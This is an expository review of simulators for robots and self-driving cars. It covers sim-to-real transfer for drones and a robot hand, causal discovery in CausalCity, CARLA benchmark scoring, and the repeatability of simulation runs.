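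Sun and colleagues warn that leaving delay out of the simulator can make a real drone oscillate or crash. When a computer on the ground controlled the drone by radio, commands took about 90 milliseconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 90 centimetres in that time. With the computer on board, the delay was below 30 milliseconds. They built both delays into the training simulator and adjusted the simulator until the real and simulated drones responded alike to a sudden command.

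In simulation, the obstacle-racing policy completed three differently shaped tracks with a 100% success rate and reached more than 10 metres per second. The team then flew its policies on a 750-gram drone without further training. They describe the real and simulated performance as nearly equivalent, and the recorded responses match closely. However, they report no success rate for the real flights or for the check in AirSim, so it's impossible to tell whether a policy that never failed in simulation failed in any real flights, or whether the AirSim check identified any bad policies before they flew.

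### Measure the physics or randomize it

E2E-Fly made limited use of domain randomization. Sun and colleagues varied the drone's starting position and speed, the placement of gates and obstacles, and the size and shape of the landing pad. They did not vary the drone's mass, thrust or drag, because they had measured them. They argue that too much randomization slows training, while too little leaves a policy unprepared for conditions outside the simulator.

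Policies that received the drone's position and speed directly worked on the real drone even though the team had added no noise to those values in training, but policies that relied on depth images needed training noise. The team didn't fly any policies trained without the other randomization, so the results don't show how much that randomization contributed.

The clearest evidence on that comes from the robotic hand that OpenAI trained in 2018, using MuJoCo for the physics and Unity for the camera images. The hand had to turn a block to up to 50 requested positions in a row without dropping it. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* reports ten attempts on the physical hand for each version of the policy. The table compares the hand's average results with the drone's.

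| Task | In simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hand, motion tracking locates the block | 43.4 turns | 18.8 turns |
| OpenAI hand, cameras locate the block | 30.0 turns | 15.2 turns |
| E2E-Fly, racing among obstacles | 100% success | No rate reported |

Even with heavy randomization, the hand lost about half of its performance or more in the real world. A policy trained without any randomization averaged only 1.1 turns on the real hand. Fixing just the physical properties, such as friction and the weight of the block, gave an average of 3.5 turns, as did leaving out effects that the simulator did not properly model, such as slack in the motors. Training without sensor noise made little difference when motion tracking located the block, with an average of 15.1, but when cameras located it, the average dropped from 15.2 to 5.9. Only the large differences are reliable, because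 there were just ten attempts and individual results with full randomization ranged from 1 to 50.

The network that located the block was also less accurate on real images, with an error of about 9 millimetres compared with about 3 on images from Unity, even though OpenAI had varied the colours, lighting and camera positions in training.

The two projects seem to disagree about randomizing physics because their machines are quite different. A quadrotor's flight in still air depends on a few numbers that researchers can measure on a test stand. A robot hand touches a block with several fingers at once, and the friction at each contact changes with wear and moisture, so a single measurement isn't enough. This suggests that vehicle simulations should use measured values for what stays constant, such as mass and motor response, and randomize what changes from day to day, such as the grip of a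 road. A delivery drone that carries a different load on each flight would need random masses even after careful measurement.

### From simulated tracks to real ones

Some of the earliest transfers from simulation involved slow wheeled robots. Because these robots drive at walking pace and can stop almost at once, the simulator's physics hardly matters and its visual fidelity matters most. In 2017, Zhu and colleagues trained a network in Unity's indoor scenes to find an object from a photograph of it. The network worked on a real robot after a little extra training on images of the real room. The later OpenBot-Fleet robots also started their training in simple Unity rooms.

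*Simulating an Autonomous System in CARLA using ROS 2* (2025) presents software for a driverless car in Formula Student, a contest in which university teams build racing cars. The team tested the complete software on a simulated competition car in CARLA, then moved it to an Nvidia computer with a stereo camera, a laser scanner and satellite positioning. Both stages use ROS 2, a framework that passes messages between a robot's programs, so the planner receives the same kind of message whether it comes from a camera or from CARLA.

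This sort of transfer makes it likely that the software will run on the real car, but it may still drive badly. If the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, the real car will take bends too fast even though every message is in the correct format.

*Development of a High-Fidelity Simulation of Silesia Ring with ROS 2 Integration* (Krecht, 2026) addresses part of that problem by modelling a real racetrack in Poland. Krecht built the track in Unity to its true dimensions for a car that competes in the Shell Eco-marathon, an energy-efficiency contest. The project uses AWSIM, an open-source driving simulator that, according to Autoware, exchanges ROS 2 messages directly instead of through a separate program. The simulated car has the same sensors as the real one, including a laser scanner, a stereo camera and an inertial measurement unit.

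Krecht validated the model with data from tests of the real vehicle and concludes that it works for developing driving software. Using a real track makes this check much easier, because a researcher can compare the real and simulated cars at the same bend. However, a good match at the Silesia Ring is evidence only about that car on that surface, and a team that wanted to race somewhere else would have to survey the new track and probably measure the grip again. For an efficiency contest, the comparison should include energy use as well as position, since two cars can follow the same line and use very different amounts of energy.

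Researchers can also transfer a sensor layout, rather than driving, from a simulator to a real vehicle. *An Open Panoramic Aerial Robot* (2026) describes a real drone whose four fisheye cameras copy the layout of RflyPano, a simulated benchmark for locating low-flying drones. The simulator had supplied the camera positions and the geometry for joining four images into one panorama. The builders still had to add electronics to synchronize the cameras and calibrate for how each one was mounted, since timing and mounting had been exact in the simulator. They then recorded flights at seven sites, which gives other researchers real panoramas to compare with the simulated ones.

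## CausalCity and controlled interventions in simulated traffic

Comparing a simulated vehicle with a real one measures how well the simulator reproduces real driving. A simulator can also rerun a scene with only one thing changed, which is impossible on a real road. If two runs start the same except that a car brakes in one and drives on in the other, any later difference between them is caused by the braking.

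McDuff, Song and colleagues (2022) presented *CausalCity*, a traffic simulator for studying such effects. It runs on AirSim and Unreal. They built it mainly for causal discovery, which here means working out from data which cars influence which others.

### Two cars and a traffic light

If car B follows car A and brakes whenever A does, a causal graph represents the cars as two points with an arrow from A to B. In traffic, influence comes and goes, so *Curb Your Attention* (2024) uses a summary graph, which has an arrow from A to B if A's motion at some moment affects B's at another. Two seconds of influence in a ten-minute drive are therefore enough for an arrow.

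An intervention sets one part of the system from outside, for example by forcing A to brake at a chosen moment. This differs from watching A brake, as an example with B moved to the next lane shows. B's driver now ignores A, but both cars are approaching the same traffic light, which is red half the time. Each car always stops at red, and at green each stops one time in ten for a reason unrelated to the light or the other car, such as a passenger getting out.

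Someone who only watches will find that B stops in about 92% of the cases in which A stops. But the light is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together although neither affects the other. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, explain the distinction with the do-operator, a notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that B stops given that A was seen to stop, while $P(B \mid do(A))$ is the probability that B stops if someone makes A stop. If the light $L$ is the only confounder, then

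$$P(B \mid do(A)) = \sum_{L} P(B \mid A, L)\,P(L) = 1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

Forcing A to stop has no effect on B, which still stops 55% of the time. A researcher who has only a recording needs to know about the light to calculate this. With a simulator, the researcher can force A to stop in a few hundred runs and count how often B stops.

A counterfactual is about one episode that has already happened. Suppose B is following A again and B's braking is $b = 0.5a + u$, where $a$ is A's braking and $u$ represents everything else about B's driver that day. In the recording, A braked at 4 metres per second squared and B at 3. The counterfactual question is how hard B would have braked if A had braked at 6.

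*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sets out Pearl's recipe for counterfactual questions. The first step, abduction, infers the hidden state from what happened, which gives $u = 3 - 2 = 1$. The next steps replace the action with $a = 6$ and predict the outcome, which gives $b = 4$. If $u$ averages zero over all drivers, the same intervention would give $b = 3$ on average. The answers differ because this driver brakes harder than average.

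A simulator makes abduction (inferring the hidden state from observations) unnecessary, because the program already stores that state. The researcher restores it, changes vehicle A's braking and runs the scene again. This works only if rerunning the scene without changes gives the same result as the original run.

### Cars that handle their own driving

According to Microsoft's announcement of its CausalCity simulator, much of the earlier work on causal reasoning used fairly simple objects and settings, sometimes just balls and cubes. More realistic scenes are laborious to write if the researcher has to specify every agent's action at every step. For example, twelve cars driving for a minute at 50 steps a second would need 36,000 commands.

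CausalCity's solution is to give each car what its developers call agency. A researcher gives the car a list of high-level actions, such as turning left at the next junction and then merging into the left lane. The car brakes for other vehicles, follows bends and stops at red lights on its own. This agency is quite modest, since the cars have no aims beyond their lists and don't learn. They are more like the cars that followed hand-written give-way rules at the eight-car junction than like the cars that learned from reward.

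A scenario file lists the cars, their starting points and their actions. A short one might contain the following.

| Car | Starting point | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oak Street, 40 metres before the junction | Left, straight, right |
| 2 | Oak Street, 60 metres before the junction | Left, straight, right |
| 3 | Mill Lane, 30 metres before the junction | Straight, straight, left |

The researcher can also set a car's speed for each leg of the journey and the distance at which it stops behind others. Weather, time of day and traffic-light timing are adjustable too, and the *CausalCity* project page suggests using them to introduce confounders. For example, a researcher could make both speed and stopping distance depend on how wet the road is. The two would then vary together although neither affected the other, and a method that inferred a causal link between them would be wrong.

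One Python command starts a scenario, and another returns the camera image with a segmentation mask, which marks the object that each pixel belongs to. The simulator also provides every vehicle's position, and researchers can record from a fixed camera, a moving one or a driver's seat. Most importantly for causal discovery, whoever wrote the scenario knows which cars they linked, so researchers can check inferred links against the true ones, which are not known in real traffic.

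### Recovering links from recordings

The developers tested existing methods on two datasets. In the toy dataset, cars drove at constant speeds and there were no traffic lights. The other dataset used the full simulation.

In the project page's example, six of twelve cars form three pairs, each with a leader and a follower, and the other six drive independently. The task is to find the three leader-follower links and predict where the cars will go.

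Methods of this kind usually rely on a weak notion of cause called Granger causality. A is a cause of B in this sense if A's past improves a prediction of B's future beyond what B's own past allows. *Curb Your Attention* writes the approach as

$$x^{t+1} \approx f_\theta\big(x^{\le t},\, f_\phi(x^{\le t})\big),$$

where $x^{\le t}$ is the motion of all the cars up to time $t$. The network $f_\phi$ guesses the graph from this motion, and $f_\theta$ uses the motion and the graph to predict the next positions. Nobody has to label the links for training. A graph that leaves out a useful link makes the predictions worse, and that error improves the next guess.

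Neural Relational Inference (NRI), from 2018, uses one network to estimate the probability of a link between each pair of objects and a second to predict their motion by passing information only along the links. The Visual Causal Discovery Network (V-CDN) starts from video and was designed for problems such as finding invisible springs and rods between moving balls. It infers which objects are connected and how, then predicts their movement. Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR) answers questions about videos of colliding objects. It identifies the objects, predicts their motion with a network, and turns each question into a short program that it runs on the result.

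Plain accuracy would be a poor score for finding links. Twelve cars form 66 pairs, so a method that reports no links at all is right about 63 of them, or 95%. The F1 score avoids this by combining precision, the share of reported links that are real, with recall, the share of real links that the method finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

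The method that reports nothing scores 0. One that reports four links, two of them correct, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 score of 0.57.

The *CausalCity* preprint (2021) plots prediction errors and F1 scores without listing exact values. According to a summary by Fatima and colleagues, prediction error grows with time, especially in the more complex dataset. Some growth is unavoidable because a small error in a car's speed adds to the error in its position every second. A wrong guess about a turn causes a much larger error because the predicted car then drives down a different street.

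Traffic lights make the links harder to recover. If a leader and follower drive at the same constant speed, the follower's path is the leader's path delayed by a fixed time, such as two seconds, and a method only has to find pairs of paths that match after a time shift. But if the leader passes a light just before it turns red and the follower waits 40 seconds, the delay grows from two seconds to 42, and the leader may have left the recorded stretch by then. Lights also create false links, because unrelated cars on the same road stop and start together, like A and B in their separate lanes. The full simulation differs from the toy dataset in speed as well as lights, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much difficulty the lights alone add. Researchers could measure this by switching the lights off in the full simulation.

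The methods received a bird's-eye view with perfect segmentation masks and every vehicle's position, which made their task considerably easier. A real car has to detect other vehicles with its own sensors, and it loses track of a follower that disappears behind a bus. The set-up is reasonable for testing causal discovery separately from vision, but it makes almost no use of Unreal's detailed streets, since a flat, top-down traffic program could have produced much the same tracks.

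Behavioural fidelity matters more here, and the developers acknowledge that their drivers are far from realistic. Real drivers hesitate, miss a turn or let someone in. Each of these behaviours changes the delay between a leader and a follower, much as a red light does.

### What a leader-follower link means

The answer key has a more basic problem. The project's *CausalCity* examples define a link as two cars with the same set of actions, one starting ahead of the other. They label the leader the intervention and the follower the outcome, and describe the leader as causing the follower to move in certain ways.

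Cars 1 and 2 in the scenario above would count as linked. If we change car 1's first action from left to right and rerun the scene, car 1 turns right, but car 2 still turns left because its own list still has "left, straight, right". By this definition, the leader's route has no effect on the follower's. Both routes come from the list, which is a common cause, as the red light was for the two cars in separate lanes.

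In a better example from Microsoft's announcement, a driver pulls over for an ambulance and wonders whether another vehicle is following the ambulance. If it is, it will turn wherever the ambulance turns. In a recording, two vehicles that were each given the same list of turns would look identical to this pair, and only an intervention would distinguish the two cases.

The developers could reply that the arrow describes how they generate the scenarios. That is correct if their script chooses the leader's actions and then copies them to the follower, because a change made before copying reaches the follower. But the arrow doesn't describe the road, where cars influence each other only through their agency. A follower close behind its leader brakes when the leader brakes, but so does any unlinked car behind another, and the answer key has no link for that pair. Once a red light has separated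 a leader from its follower, the leader's braking no longer affects the follower, but the key still links them.

A high F1 score on this dataset therefore shows that a method can match routes, which is useful but much easier than finding causes. A Granger-style method would even be right by its own standard, because the leader's past does help predict the follower's future. Routes can also match by chance. If cars choose at random among left, right and straight at four junctions, two unrelated cars make the same choices once in 81 cases. With 63 unlinked pairs, that is about 0.8 accidental matches per scenario, though most of these pairs would start in different streets.

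A fairly simple repair seems to be having the follower's script read the leader's most recent turn during the run and copy it. Researchers could then check each link by changing the leader's route and confirming that the follower's changes too. According to the project page, the simulator already allows one vehicle's action to be tied to another's. The page also suggests repeating a scenario with different interventions to answer "what if" questions. The published tests used only leader-follower links.

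In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) at Oxford used links with a better claim to be causal. Their scenes have a two-car convoy, in which the follower reacts to the leader, and a third car that drives independently. The method simulates what each driver would have done if another car had behaved differently, and infers a link if the driver's behaviour changes. It therefore makes its own interventions, whereas NRI and V-CDN use only the recording. Fatima and colleagues report that the method takes 3.16 seconds to run. A car moving at 14 metres per second travels 44 metres in that time, so the method is too slow for a driving decision.

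Howard and Kunze (2023) also tested methods that only observe, using two sets of real recordings and a synthetic one, in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*. One real set came from 20 autonomous vehicles that recorded over a thousand hours of driving in Palo Alto, California. The researchers extracted 50 convoys from its scenes by hand, each lasting at least ten seconds. The methods did well on the synthetic convoys but worse on the real ones, where interactions are rare and keep changing. This is a good reason to expect lower scores on real roads than in CausalCity, even with a corrected answer key.

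### Later experiments moved to CARLA

CausalCity has not been widely used. A university publication page lists nine Scopus citations for the paper by McDuff and colleagues, and the 2026 causal driving experiments described below that rely on a simulator all use CARLA. Fatima and colleagues discuss CausalCity as earlier work but run their own tests in CARLA. Microsoft ended support for AirSim in 2022, which probably discouraged adoption. CausalCity is also harder to modify than an open-source simulator because it comes as a compiled program with its own version of AirSim's Python library.

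*CityLifeSim* (Wang, Ofek and colleagues, 2022), which shares some developers with CausalCity, extends the same idea of agency to pedestrians, who can hurry to a junction, cross the road and wait for a bus. Researchers can set how much risk each pedestrian takes and how easily the surroundings influence them. The released dataset covers six scenarios with 128 pedestrians each, but its main test is tracking people in video, and it doesn't test whether a method can find causes.

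In the CARLA studies, researchers usually change the scene and measure the effect, which avoids the problem of the shared list. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied which surrounding objects affect a self-driving car's plan. A common shortcut is to read the planner's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much information a network takes from each input. The researchers compared these weights with a direct test on more than 80,000 scenes, removing one object at a time and recording the new plan.

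If removing object $o$ changes the planned speed by $\Delta v_o$ and the planned path by an average of $d_o$, the object's relevance is

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{d_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right),$$

and the object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is above 1. The two thresholds are there because the planner, PlanT 2.0, is sensitive to the order in which it receives the objects. Shuffling them changes the plan even if the scene stays the same, and 99% of those changes are below the thresholds. Suppose that without a slow van ahead the planned speed rises from 7 to 12 metres per second and the path moves by 0.3 metres. The ratios are 2.5 and 0.2, so the van is relevant.

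Attention identified the relevant objects well on straight roads with one lane in each direction. It did worse on multi-lane roads and at junctions, where it missed some relevant objects and selected others that had little or no effect. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways of combining the attention weights, and using only the network's last layer worked worst. Because the study covered 80,000 scenes and measured the objects' effects directly, it is strong evidence against treating attention as a sign of causal influence, at least for this planner.

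However, removing one object at a time can miss relevant objects. If two cars are waiting side by side across the road ahead, the planner still brakes when either one is removed, because the other is in the way. Neither car then counts as relevant, although together they are the only reason for braking. Removing pairs would catch this, but a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs to test. The thresholds are also quite high, so an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant.

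Zhang and colleagues used reruns to test driving world models, networks that generate video of what a car's camera would record. Developers often describe these models as able to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a car's camera filmed a red car coming out of a side street, and someone asks what the camera would have filmed if the driver of the car carrying it had accelerated. The red car should still come out, but the usual procedure gives the model only the new speed and the video from before the red car appeared, so nothing in the input indicates that the red car is coming.

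To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 186 cases three times in CARLA. One run was the original, another changed only the ego car's motion (the ego car is the one with the camera), and the last had the changed motion but no red car or similar event. They then scored how far a generated video $\hat Y$ resembled the changed run $P$ more than the run without the event, $U$:

$$\text{Rec}(\hat Y) = \frac{\Delta(\hat Y) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P) - \Delta(U)}$$

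Here $\Delta$ is a video's similarity to $P$ minus its similarity to $U$. A score of 0 means the event is missing, and 1 means the video reproduces it. The table gives the scores from one of the two image-comparison networks, with and without the footage of what really happened.

| World model | Earlier video and new motion only | With the later footage |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 |

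The models' weights were the same in both columns, so the improvement comes from the added footage and how the method uses it. Much of the improvement is almost guaranteed, because the method moves the filmed objects into the new camera view and has the model fill in the gaps. The comparison convincingly demonstrates what the usual procedure lacks.

This kind of counterfactual is narrow because all the other vehicles follow fixed scripts and behave the same whatever the ego car does. Zhang and colleagues restrict the predictions to one second because, they argue, drivers need about that long to react. Over five seconds, the driver of the red car might see the ego car speeding up and wait. A rerun could show this only if the simulated driver reacted as a real one would, and CausalCity lacked that behavioural fidelity.

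Fatima and colleagues used a causal graph to help train simulated cars, which often got stuck, for up to 70% of an episode. A rule that reversed a stuck car made the rewards worse, because the policy had never learned to drive on from the positions where the rule left the car. The researchers built a graph from driving logs, used it to estimate each action's collision risk, and included that risk in the reward while training a PPO policy together with the reversing rule. Reward, distance and speed all improved, and in 9 of 20 roundabout episodes the car never needed to reverse.

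They estimate risk as $P(\text{collision} \mid \text{action}, \text{state})$ and use it to approximate the effect of an intervention. The approximation is good only if the state includes every important confounder. If cars in the logs braked hard mainly when a crash was already close, and the state doesn't record how close, braking will look dangerous. Researchers can check the estimate directly in CARLA by restoring a saved moment, forcing each action many times and counting the collisions.

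Counterfactual questions now also appear in tests of driving models that answer in words. In one question from *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a truck is parked on the other side of the road, and the model must say yes or no to whether the car could have kept going without adjusting its steering if the truck had started drifting half a lane towards the centre line. The model must also predict the car's position at three moments over the next 1.5 seconds, during which the car would travel about 9 metres at its current speed. Asking for both is sensible, since a model could guess the yes-or-no answer correctly half the time and still predict a path that hits the truck.

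## CARLA driving tests and the repeatability of their results

The counterfactual tests in CARLA depend on a scene turning out the same way when a researcher reruns it without changes, but often it doesn't. The problem also affects work other than causal studies, because a large share of research on self-driving cars reports scores from CARLA.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) presented CARLA as an open-source layer over Unreal Engine 4. At the time, open racing simulators had no pedestrians or junctions, and commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V gave researchers little control over the scene and no detailed record of broken traffic rules. A team of artists made CARLA's streets, cars and people from scratch so that anyone could use them freely.

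### Server, client and clock

CARLA consists of two programs. The server simulates and renders the world. The client, written in Python, sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. It can also reset the world, change the weather, set the number of cars and pedestrians, and move the cameras.

The first version of CARLA had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. It had ordinary cameras and "pseudo-sensors" that return the exact distance or type of object at every pixel. A researcher can feed this exact data to a planner to find out which of its errors come from planning. Benchmarks now use twelve towns, and cars can also carry laser scanners and radar.

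Scripts control the other road users. Cars keep to their lanes, obey lights and speed limits, and choose a direction at junctions. Pedestrians follow a map weighted to favour pavements and crossings over the rest of the road, so they mostly cross at the crossings. In the original version, a pedestrian hit by a car disappeared and a new one appeared somewhere else.

By default, the CARLA server runs in asynchronous mode, as fast as it can and without waiting for the client. If a policy takes 0.2 seconds to choose an action, a car at 14 metres per second travels 2.8 metres in the meantime. In synchronous mode, the server computes one step and then waits for the client to request the next, so the car doesn't move while the policy is computing. The CARLA documentation page *Synchrony and time-step* recommends synchronous mode with a fixed step when precision matters. At 0.05 seconds per step,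 the server computes 20 steps for each simulated second.

Synchronous mode lets laboratories with different computers run the same test. However, the test does not penalize a slow policy, which would react late on a real road.

### The comparison of 2017

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used CARLA to compare three ways of driving. The first was a modular pipeline in which a network labelled the road and obstacles, hand-written rules chose a path, and a conventional controller followed it. The second was a policy trained to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. The third was a policy trained by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving.

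Every policy received directions such as "turn left at the next intersection". The table gives the share of trips completed in time on the hardest task, which included other cars and pedestrians.

| Method | Training town | Training town, new weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Imitation | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

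A car could complete a trip without driving safely, because collisions didn't end the trip and cars could ignore traffic lights. In the training town, the imitation policy hit another car about once every 3.3 kilometres.

The new town was much harder than new weather, probably because the policies had trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. The poor result for reinforcement learning is weak evidence against the method. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped training at 10 million steps because the simulator was slow, while hundreds of millions were common elsewhere. They also could not feasibly search for good training settings.

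### Computing a driving score

Later benchmarks combine progress and safety in one driving score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for $n$ routes as

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j} p_{ij},$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each infraction $j$ multiplies the result by a penalty $p_{ij}$. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

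On long routes, the formula can give a car a higher score for stopping early than for finishing. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 12-kilometre route. It scores 16.7 × 0.6² = 6.0 if it stops after two kilometres, but only 100 × 0.6¹², or 0.2, if it finishes the route. Some benchmarks therefore use a normalized score that adjusts the penalties for distance.

Scores also depend on the rules about slow driving. One protocol multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car is too slow, while another reports speed separately and allows more time. The Hydra-NeXt system scores 65.9 under the first and 73.9 under the second, so a table that mixes the two can rank systems incorrectly.

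### What the expert sees and the learner cannot

Many of the systems on these benchmarks learn by imitating an expert program. The expert reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, while the learner has only its sensors. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied how this difference harms the learner.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. The expert brakes because it has the pedestrian's position. The learner's camera shows only the van, so in its training example the car brakes for no visible reason. The learner may learn to brake for vans, or to treat braking as random. The expert also has the exact speed of other cars, so it can pass close in front of an oncoming one. A learner that copies this manoeuvre with only a rough estimate of the speed may crash.

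The expert also has the whole route, whereas the learner gets only one target point ahead. Nguyen and colleagues found that learners steered straight for this point, even when another car was in the way.

They changed the expert so that it ignored road users outside the learner's view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left wider margins at junctions. They then removed a part of the learner's network that gave the target point too much influence, and gave the learner three target points instead of one. The table shows the driving score after each change on Bench2Drive, which has short routes, and Longest6 v2, which has longer ones.

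| Change, added to those above | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and learner | 83.6 | 22.5 |
| Expert limited to what the learner can observe | 84.9 | 34.1 |
| Network part removed | 87.3 | 40.7 |
| Three target points | 89.3 | 42.1 |

The first change, a new expert, is the most informative because the network and the amount of data stayed the same and the new expert drove about as well as the old one. Learning from the new expert added 11.5 points on the longer routes. With more data and sensors, the final learner, TransFuser v6, scored 95.2 and 62.

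### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes the three common sets of routes. The CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's public contest, has 20 official validation routes that average 12.4 kilometres. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres, with simpler situations. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 situations, such as a car cutting in.

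Bench2Drive was the dominant closed-loop benchmark by 2026, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). The next table, with figures from Nguyen and colleagues, shows why its scores should not be read on their own.

| Driver | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 69.1% | 7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.2% | 22 |
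| TransFuser v5 | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |
| LEAD expert | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |

TransFuser v6 is within two points of the expert on the Bench2Drive driving score but ten points behind on success rate, the share of routes completed without an infraction. Most of this difference arises because the driving score gives partial credit for failed routes. If 13 routes in 100 contain one collision with a vehicle and the rest are perfect, the success rate is 87%, but the driving score is 94.8 because each failed route still earns 60 points.

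Long routes in an unfamiliar town remain very hard. On the Leaderboard's validation routes, TransFuser v6 had a normalized score of 4.0 when its training data excluded the test town and 14.7 when the town was included, while an expert program scored 58.5. The newer *MOVER* (2026) reports a baseline with 89.5 points and a 78.2% success rate on Bench2Drive, so that benchmark's short routes still distinguish between current systems.

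Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several faults in Bench2Drive's test program. Its comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still; the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The default controller can also replace a model's steering with an angle towards the target point. The effect of this replacement differed sharply between the two models they tested, so it could change how models rank.

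These benchmarks still run on Unreal Engine 4. CARLA's developers released version 0.10 on Unreal Engine 5 in December 2024, but Nguyen and colleagues used version 0.9.15, which runs on Unreal Engine 4. CARLA's *Releases* also lists 0.9.16, a later version for the older engine. Moving a benchmark to Unreal Engine 5 would change its lighting and vehicle physics, so researchers would have to rerun previously tested driving systems before comparing their scores with new ones.

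### Why identical runs diverge

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) examines why a game engine can give different results from the same starting conditions. A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding error every time, so rounding error alone does not explain the differences, although people often blame it.

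Test results can vary when the order of calculations changes. In computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. An engine divides its work into threads that run on several processor cores, and the operating system decides when each thread runs. If another program briefly needs a core, the engine may add the forces on a car in a different order and get a very slightly different sum. A busy computer can also delay a thread enough to change how many physics updates the engine completes in one pass of its loop.

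Variable time steps cause larger differences, because their length depends on how busy the computer is. With the simplest update rule, a car that brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after 9.75 metres if the steps last 0.05 seconds and after 9.5 metres if they last 0.1.

Collisions magnify small differences between runs. The engine checks for contact only at each step, so a car that is a millimetre further forward may hit another car one step earlier, at a different depth and angle. The engine then pushes the two cars apart in a different direction, and they spin away along different paths.

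### A thousand repeats at a T-junction

Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA 0.9.6 using synchronous mode and a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, which rules out variable steps as the cause. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed lists of points at a T-junction. The researchers ran each of six tests 1,000 times and recorded every position ten times per simulated second. They also ran other programs to vary the load on the processor and graphics card between 0 and 95%.

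For each road user at each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of its position across the runs and reported the largest value. They considered a deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable. The last column leaves out everything after a collision and all runs with a load above 75%.

| Test | All results | Restricted results |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
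| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The pedestrians' movements probably repeated so well because pedestrians follow a path without tyre or suspension forces. In the fourth test, the path of a car not involved in the accident also began to differ between runs about five seconds after the collision. A crash can therefore make measurements elsewhere in the scene unreliable.

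Chance and colleagues advise keeping the load at or below 75% and ending a test at the first collision. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the spread in results but didn't remove it. In an earlier trial, Unreal's settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that thread scheduling causes the spread, but the link between load and spread doesn't prove it.

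The 59-centimetre figure is a standard deviation, so the largest gap between two runs could be much bigger. If 999 out of 1,000 runs leave the car in the same place and one leaves it 19 metres away, the standard deviation is about 60 centimetres. Likewise, a test can meet the 1-centimetre limit with one run 30 centimetres off, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision. In early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were more than 10 centimetres off. Someone who repeated that test only 100 times would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

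The test also had no driving policy. A policy reacts to what it observes, so a small difference can change its decision.

### Later checks

CARLA's developers have tried to make runs repeatable. They announced a mode in which the same seed should produce the same traffic (CARLA, 2020). According to the documentation, repeated runs will have the same outcome if the client also switches on synchronous mode before loading the world, reloads the world for every repetition and sends commands in batches.

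Tests of driving policies can give different results when repeated. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 scenarios ten times each and found that 31.3% were flaky, meaning that the number of infractions of at least one kind varied between runs. At one junction, depending on the run, the same policy got through safely, hit a red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then caused several collisions.

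Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin also ran this check on Bench2Drive in CARLA 0.9.15. They report in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that 96 of the 220 scenarios, or 43.6%, were flaky. In 217 of them, two runs differed within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause lies in how CARLA sets up a scene. A fault in the set-up should be easier to repair than one in the physics.

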